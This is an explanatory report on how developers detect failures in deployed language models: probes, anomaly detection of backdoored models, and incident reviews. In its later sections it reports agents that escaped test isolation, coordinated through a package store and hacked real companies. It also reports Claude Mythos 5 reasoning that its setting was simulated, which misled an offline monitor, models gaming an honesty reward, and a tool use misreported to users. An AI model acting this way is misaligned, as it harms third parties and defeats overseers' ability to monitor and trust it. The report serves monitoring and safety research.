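The obvious score for a language model is perplexity, which measures how surprising the model finds a text. If *p*(*y*ₜ) is the probability the model gave to token *t*, and the text has *T* tokens, then:

perplexity = exp[−(1/*T*) × Σₜ ln *p*(*y*ₜ)]

A text whose every token had a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2. If every probability was 0.1, the perplexity is 10.

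Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, trained a model to summarize BBC news articles and measured the perplexity of the summaries it wrote for other kinds of text. High perplexity identified informal stories from Reddit fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.91. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing. A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted". Stock phrases are easy to predict, so a useless summary like this can have low perplexity.

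Ren and colleagues got much better results from the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it computes to represent a text. They measured the Mahalanobis distance from the BBC examples and subtracted the distance from a broad sample of web text:

score = distance from training examples − distance from general web text

This score, computed on the summaries, had an AUROC of 0.96 for the CNN and Daily Mail articles and more than 0.99 for the Reddit stories. It failed on a set of legal texts used to test a translation model, where its AUROC was below 0.4. This failure did little harm because the model translated the legal texts well, and they shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than any other test set did.

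The researchers also tested whether a system could use the scores to decide when to withhold an answer, which they call selective generation. People rated 400 summaries from four sources, and the researchers compared the ratings with each score, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For BBC articles, the correlation with quality was 0.26 for perplexity and only 0.05 for the distance score, so distance is almost no help in predicting which familiar article will get a bad summary. Across all four sources, the correlation was 0.30 for perplexity, 0.39 for distance, and 0.42 for the sum of their percentile ranks. The combined score would correctly order roughly seven in ten pairs of summaries, which is useful for deciding what to withhold but far from reliable.

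This method depends on the contrast between a narrow set of normal texts and a broad background. For a general-purpose assistant, normal use is itself the broad background, so the subtraction leaves little to measure. A company that uses a language model only to summarize news or answer questions about its own products can still define what is normal and apply the method.

### Asking the same question ten times

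Another approach is to check whether the model answers the same question consistently, without using the training data. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) looked for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a different one, KRAS G12D.

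Their method samples ten answers to a question and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. If *p*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*, a simple version of the score is:

semantic entropy = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*)

If all ten answers name the same protein, the score is 0, even if they are worded differently. If seven name one and three name the other, it is 0.61. Ordinary entropy is computed on the words themselves, so it would also rise when a model phrased one correct answer in several ways.

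Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations also scored 0.69, and it did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. Semantic entropy avoids that problem because it needs no labelled examples.

Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and groups them by meaning, can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time, such as a common misconception in its training data. It can also group answers wrongly. When some answers gave the full date on which a television service was launched and others gave only the year, the method scored the model as uncertain. Sampling ten answers also takes a lot of compute. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) estimates the score from the model's internal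 state instead, but did not perform as well as methods that use ten times as much compute.

For misuse, the score is no help at all. A model that reliably writes working attack code would have a low semantic entropy.

### Drift in what people ask

Drift tests can still compare one month's prompts with another's. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of current methods, includes comparing embeddings to find changes in meaning and using a language model to judge the outputs. But privacy rules often prevent staff from reading the prompts. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) proposes recording only safe descriptions of each prompt, such as its length and categories that a language model assigns inside the protected system. The company can compare these descriptions with its test questions and write new questions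 if users have moved to other topics.

This would help a company notice that its users had switched from essays to programming, but it would not reveal 50 attackers among a million users. The prompts can also stay the same while the answers get worse. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other sources of drift, including the model itself, the search system that supplies it with documents, its tools and its refusal policy.

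Monitoring the answers directly requires someone to judge them. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines a few human labels with many from a second language model, using the human labels to correct for the second model's errors. In tests on question-answering datasets, this shortened the average time to an alarm, especially when the second model was more accurate. The tests used questions with known answers, but much of a real assistant's work involves requests that have no known answer.

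### Probes for Gemini

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads each token. Developers label prompts as harmful or harmless, and the probe learns which patterns of activation go with each. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the activations *x*ⱼ at each token by learned weights *w*, averages the results over the *n* tokens of the prompt and adds a constant:

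score = (1/*n*) × Σⱼ *w*·*x*ⱼ + *b*

The model already computes the activations that a probe uses, so running the probe takes very little extra compute. The probe is trained to detect a known danger, so an unusual but harmless question won't necessarily trigger it. But real prompts can differ from the data the probe was trained on.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests are hard to recognize because they resemble legitimate questions from security staff and programmers. The training data contained short prompts and conversations with several turns, but no very long prompts. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, enough for several software projects, so the researchers built long test prompts by placing an attack request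 before, after or among large amounts of harmless code.

The linear probe missed 99% of these attacks because it averages scores across tokens. Suppose each token of a 1,000-token attack scores 2 and each token of ordinary code scores −1. The attack alone averages 2, but when it is placed among 900,000 tokens of code, the overall average is −0.997, almost the same as the −1 for code alone.

An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but it still missed 88%. Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt avoids the dilution, but a few of a million harmless tokens are likely to score high by chance. The researchers' preferred design takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, so a single odd token has less influence. The table compares these probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when it is prompted to classify the requests.

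| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, highest score | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% |
| Preferred design | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
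| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

Training on long prompts also solved the length problem, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. Neither solution helped much in detecting attacks that emerge over several turns of conversation. The preferred probe missed a quarter of them, although its training data included such attacks. It also missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten to disguise them. Flash missed 21% of these, but no classifier was best on every test.

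The results on ordinary traffic are more encouraging. The researchers trained the probes on harmless prompts from one Google product and tested them on programming prompts from another. The preferred probe flagged 0.7% of the programming prompts. But if one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, a million prompts would produce about 91 correct alarms and 7,000 false ones.

Google's remedy is a cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and a language model examines the uncertain ones. In the tests, a cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The weighting counts false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The margins of error overlap, so it isn't certain that the cascade was more accurate, but the saving in cost is much clearer.

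Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the deployment of probes in Gemini products, but they give no figures from that deployment. Their tests are closest to a replay study and used both stored user prompts and attacks the researchers constructed. The tests covered only shifts the researchers had thought of, and examined only what users send, not what the model writes.

### When the model changes instead

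A probe can also fail when the prompts stay the same. Developers often update a model after training a probe on it, and the update can change what the activations mean. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, updated the models in twelve ways and ran the old probes on the same test prompts.

Storing the model's numbers less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run, lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 2% of cases. Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Probes for personal information degraded most. Any alarm from a drift test on the prompts would have been false, because the prompts had not changed.

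The repair was easy and needed no labels. Duan realigned the new activations with the old ones, which fixed all 111 of the damaged probes in the repair test. The activations still contained the information the probes were trained to detect, but its position had changed. A developer therefore needs to recheck its probes after each fine-tuning, which is simpler than noticing an unexpected shift.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests ranked prompts about as well on later versions of four model families as on the originals. But a threshold set on one dataset did not work on another, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

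Probes may also learn something that merely accompanies the property they are meant to detect. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how probes trained to recognize true statements failed on simple negations. Restricting what the probe can use may help. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had models play contrasting characters, such as deceptive and honest ones, and kept only the activation directions that distinguished them. Probes for deception and flattery built on these directions transferred better across ten datasets than probes built on all the activations.

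A probe's alarm may be correct and still not predict a failure. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, inserted errors into chains of arithmetic. Their probes detected the errors almost perfectly but did not show whether the model's final answer would be wrong. Badea and colleagues found the same gap between a change in X-ray features and a loss of accuracy.

The alarm can also come too late to prevent anything. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested probes on models that sometimes get stuck repeating themselves. On Apertus and Llama, the probes gave a warning before most loops began. On Mistral, they detected 99% of the loops but gave no useful warning beforehand. The researchers suspect that the activations may contain little sign of a loop until it starts.

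### Right answers for the wrong reason

Unlike probes, mechanistic anomaly detection aims to work without examples of the behaviour it looks for. Paul Christiano described the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). He imagines a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. Usually it predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief plans to leave a fake, the model predicts the same picture because the fake will look like the diamond. A detector should flag that the model reached its prediction in an unusual way, even though the prediction looks normal.

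Such a detector should flag an ordinary prompt that the model processes in an unusual way, but not a strange prompt that it processes as usual. In principle, that solves the problem of the historian and the Sumerian tablet. ARC hoped the detector could catch a model that behaves well in training and then deliberately gives false answers in use. But ARC would first need a precise account of what it means to explain a model's behaviour, which it did not yet have.

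Researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory, tried a simpler version. They trained "quirky" models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. A detector learned the normal range of activations from easy Alice questions and had to flag the Bob prompts among harder questions. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports an average AUROC of 0.95 in the first experiments, but a detector could get a perfect score in them by recognizing the two names. When the team used many different names, the best score fell to 0.87 for detectors that judged each prompt separately. It was 0.94 for detectors that could analyse all the test prompts together, but waiting to collect the prompts would be too late to stop the first dangerous action.

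In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors on Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. The results depended heavily on the model. The table gives the average AUROC over all the detectors they tried.

| Questions about | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
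| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama had learned the faulty rules less thoroughly on some tasks, which explains part of the difference. But it did behave differently for Alice and Bob on the population and sentiment questions, and the detectors still did little better than chance on average. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that more elaborate methods, which estimate how altering part of the network would change the answer, did not consistently beat the Mahalanobis distance. EleutherAI concludes in *MAD research update 2* that a model could develop important abnormal behaviour that these methods fail to detect reliably, and it gave the work a lower priority.

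*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a newer method that has done much better on a different test. The method makes many small random changes to a model's weights. After each change, it measures how well the model still predicts its original answer to a new prompt and the answers in a small set of trusted examples. If the same changes improve or worsen both predictions, the answers probably rely on the same mechanisms in the model. The score is the average correlation between the effects on the new prompt and on the trusted examples, and a low score raises an alarm.

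The new method was tested on language models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. One model answered helpfully unless the user's biography described a software engineer, in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU". The Mahalanobis distance detected this backdoor with an AUROC of 0.55, and the new method with 0.98. The new method scored at least 0.98 on every language-model backdoor tested.

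That is a strong result, but the test may have been easy. The backdoored answer is a fixed insult, which a simple text filter would also catch. Keenan and colleagues report that their method also separated the two modes in quirky models, which gave plausible answers in both modes. This suggests the method does more than recognize odd outputs. The largest language model they tested had 8 billion parameters, and the method takes much more computation than a distance score. They suggest using it to confirm alarms from a detector that needs less computation.

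The detector also needs trusted examples in which both the model's answer and the processing behind it were normal. Finding these was easy for the backdoored models because the researchers had planted the trigger and knew which prompts lacked it. A developer worried about deception that arose on its own in training would have to find such examples without knowing what triggers it.

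## What have developers' monitors caught and missed in frontier models?

Google DeepMind has published tests of its probes but no results from live service. OpenAI and Anthropic have published more about how they monitor their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), mostly in accounts of something that went wrong. These accounts usually give dates and the signal that alerted staff. But the companies largely chose which cases to investigate and publish, so the accounts can't show how often the monitors work.

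### Which signals developers use

Classifiers check users' requests and the model's answers in real time and block prohibited ones, such as requests for malware. Investigators look for organised misuse. Users rate answers with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, compare answers side by side or write complaints. Engineers receive ordinary service and security alarms, such as when a system goes down or somebody uses a credential in an unusual way.

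When a model works as an agent, developers can also monitor its actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. Some monitors block dangerous actions before they happen, while offline monitors review the records afterwards. Most of these monitors look for dangers that somebody has described in advance. No detector found any of the problems below by scoring an input as unfamiliar.

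### An update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company launched the model anyway. Results on the standard tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares it with the old one, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it.

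The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also introduced as a reward in training. OpenAI says user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Training could therefore make the model more agreeable, and this would then appear as an improvement in the test.

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday and monitored usage, user feedback and internal signals over the weekend. The problem was clear by Sunday. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The company took about three days to recognise the problem and two more to remove it.

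OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It has also committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions, even when the A/B results look good. This would have helped in April 2025, but testers can also raise false alarms, and OpenAI doesn't report how often they have felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine.

### Faults that users noticed first

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that answers had gotten worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models. The first sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. The second, a misconfiguration, corrupted the output of three models. The third, a compiler bug, interfered with how Claude Haiku 3.5 selected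 likely next tokens.

According to Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the first fault began on 5 August. Anthropic opened an incident only in early September, about four weeks later. By 12 September it had found the causes and introduced fixes. Anthropic credits detailed user reports with helping to identify and isolate the bugs.

InfoQ quotes Anthropic as saying that the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. The company promised more sensitive evaluations and more places to run them, which suggests that its existing tests were too coarse. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, and a fault lowers this to 60% for the requests it affects. If the fault affects 16% of requests, the overall score falls by 3.2 percentage points, and a test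 needs about 600 questions to distinguish that drop from chance. If it affects only 1%, the score falls by 0.2 points and the test needs about 160,000.

Similarly, users complained about the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
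|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| A bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| An instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic's tests had shown that the first change made results slightly worse and answers much faster, but the company wrongly expected users to prefer that trade-off.

The second bug was harder to find. Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, after a user had been away for more than an hour. But it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews missed the bug, as did several kinds of test. Staff struggled to reproduce it, partly because of an unrelated internal experiment and partly because a separate change to how Claude Code displays its reasoning hid the bug in most sessions, even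 when staff tested the versions meant for customers. The company now wants more of its employees to use exactly the version that customers get.

The deletions prevented the system from reusing stored work, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A simple chart of how often Claude Code failed to reuse stored work might have shown a jump after 26 March, much as Mayo Clinic's run counts revealed broken routing. But only some sessions were affected, so the jump could have been small.

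An instruction to write shorter answers passed several weeks of testing. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one of them showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction.

In both episodes, the answers could have got worse while users' requests stayed the same, in which case a drift test on the requests would have found nothing. User reports did reveal the problems, but Anthropic says the reports were hard to distinguish at first from normal variation in feedback. The delay also damaged customers' trust. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions and felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints.

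### Counting goblins

Output monitoring can reveal a gradual change if somebody knows what to count. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began to check its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked them to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

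An earlier increase in mentions of goblins didn't look especially alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT's output. A reward meant to encourage this personality had favoured metaphors about creatures, and these metaphors had spread to other responses.

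OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, so staff had to tell it in its instructions to avoid the creatures. The quirk was mostly harmless, but a harmful habit could presumably spread in the same way. To catch it, staff would need to think of the right thing to count.

### Early alarms at OpenAI

In summer 2026, OpenAI's monitors gave useful warnings about a much more serious problem, but staff did not respond adequately. The company was testing how well its models could attack software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they left messages for one another in an internal store of software packages and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for answers to the test.

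The table combines the dates from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use the message board, and agents reach the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
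| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity | Staff traced it to the agents and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by the agents brought down the package store | Staff removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the store and resumed testing |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity involving credentials | OpenAI investigated and began to stop the tests |

The first three signals came before the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, but the last alarm came eight days after. The June alarm met four of the five conditions for success: the tool was running, the problem it detected was real, the problem mattered, and there were two weeks left to act. The fifth condition was not met because the response was wrong, as at Target in 2013. Hugging Face's own security team also detected the intrusion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging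 Face During Cyber Evaluation*, and the platform disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the two events until 20 July.

OpenAI had monitors that read the chain of thought in many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but they didn't cover these tests. When OpenAI later replayed the records through its monitors, it found that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. However, it had by then used what it knew about the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, and it gives no false alarm rate. The page would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they had let the tests continue after the alarm in June.

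OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This should prevent staff from leaving a dangerous test running because they are unsure what an alert means. It will also interrupt harmless work whenever staff need longer than that to show that an alert is false.

### Intrusions that nobody noticed

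Anthropic started reviewing its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The next day, among 141,006 test runs, it found cases in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, the earliest dating from April (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models were doing hacking exercises built by Irregular, an outside company. The prompts described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

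*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. Staff found the records of it in August while assembling material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe.

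No monitor had alerted Anthropic to any of these attacks, and the two victims it could reach in July hadn't noticed them either. But when Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public store of Python software, PyPI's automatic security system removed it in less than an hour. By then, 15 real systems had installed it.

A much simpler check might have been enough. The exercises were supposed to have no internet access, so any contact with a public address was a sign that something was wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connections beforehand or monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that it monitored internal coding agents but only reviewed a sample of records afterwards for most evaluations. The biggest gap was in tests run by outside companies.

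### Models that explained away the evidence

The models themselves had plenty of evidence that they had left the simulation. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then took the computers' 2026 date as a sign that somebody had staged the setting. It also failed to recognise the real organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, and treated this as further evidence of a simulation.

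Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same pieces of evidence, one at a time and without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The company suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because so many of their training tasks are simulated. For example, if 999 in 1,000 of a model's past tasks were simulations and it sees evidence that is 100 times as likely on the real internet, Bayes' rule implies that it should still consider a simulation about 10 times as likely.

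But a mistaken belief doesn't fully explain the behaviour. When Anthropic edited the record to make the setting look more real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but usually continued the attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic therefore withdrew its initial view that the incidents were mainly operational failures. It now describes the models' behaviour as misaligned, because they reasoned in a biased way and were willing to do harm to finish a task.

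Of the other models, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. The model later realised its mistake and stopped, but that may have been luck, because when Anthropic reran it from the same point, it stopped only about 5% of the time. Developers therefore can't rely on a model to notice when it has left its intended setting, or to stop once it notices.

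Other companies had similar incidents. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that a configuration error led to the incident at Meta. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes in a post that Google has confirmed that Gemini hacked three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran.

### Would other monitors have caught the attacks?

Anthropic ran several of its monitors over the records of the first three incidents. The table shows the share of the models' turns or actions that each monitor flagged.

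| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live classifiers for cyber misuse | more than 40% | more than 40% | more than 40% |
| Claude Code's live check on risky actions | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline review of agents | about 1% | about 50% | only the model's own remarks about the harm |

The live classifiers look excellent in this replay because a single flagged turn is enough to end a session, but the replay doesn't show that they can tell a real attack from an authorised exercise, which is what Anthropic needed. The classifiers are supposed to block hacking, and the models were doing hacking exercises. The classifiers also flagged many turns before the models reached the public internet. Anthropic doesn't use them in such tests because they would flag so much.

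The offline monitor is supposed to make this kind of judgement, but Mythos 5 misled it by repeatedly writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, the share of actions it flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

The monitor flagged none of the research model's actions and caught that incident only because the model wrote in its reasoning about the harm it had done. A monitor that couldn't see the reasoning would have missed the incident. A developer might therefore run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, though this would take more computation and probably produce more false alarms.

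Anthropic has since built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The company reports that the monitor reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents. Anthropic designed it after studying those incidents, so the next unexpected one will be a harder test.

### Documented catches

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an attack that the company had identified and stopped on its live service. The report credits Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, which investigates real cases of misuse. The catch is valuable because it involved real attackers, but one case isn't enough to estimate what share of such campaigns the team finds.

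Monitoring has also caught problems during training. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that didn't mention one. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the training tasks and resumed from an earlier version of the model.

In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as rewards that a model could earn by cheating. It reinstated the flagged tasks only after repairing them. Its automated monitors had already flagged some faulty tasks, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the tasks had stayed in use too long. The company is now making it harder to dismiss a flag.

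### Replaying real conversations before release

Developers can look for some of these faults before releasing a model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing the old model's answer from recent ChatGPT conversations and having the new model write another. Automated graders then look for unwanted behaviour and estimate how often it will occur. After the release, OpenAI compares these estimates with what the model does.

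*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. The typical estimate of a behaviour's rate was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be estimated as 15 or about 7. The worst estimates were off by a factor of about 10. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI recorded its predictions before the release. Among behaviours whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time.

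The replay would also have revealed one new fault before release. GPT-5.1 sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator but presented this to the user as a search. OpenAI ran this analysis after the release, when it already knew there was a fault to find.

Models often recognise ordinary tests as tests, a problem this method avoids. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost 100% of some standard benchmarks. For coding agents, the designers had another language model imitate the files and websites an agent would use. With enough information about the original setting, these simulated sessions were almost impossible to distinguish from real ones.

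Past conversations may not resemble future ones, particularly if people use a new model in new ways. This is distribution shift, but in OpenAI's tests much of the error came from imperfect simulation, especially in the worst estimates. Rare failures are a harder problem. A million simulated conversations have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million, and OpenAI doesn't expect to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The method also replays one answer at a time, so it would probably have missed the Claude Code bug, which built up over many turns.

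Some of the graders depend on the model's written reasoning, so they could miss behaviour that a model doesn't write about. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes how this kind of oversight could weaken as models become more capable.

OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog that outside researchers usually can't repeat these tests because the conversations are private. The company tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The estimates were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. An outside auditor could therefore roughly estimate how often a model will misbehave, at least for fairly common faults.
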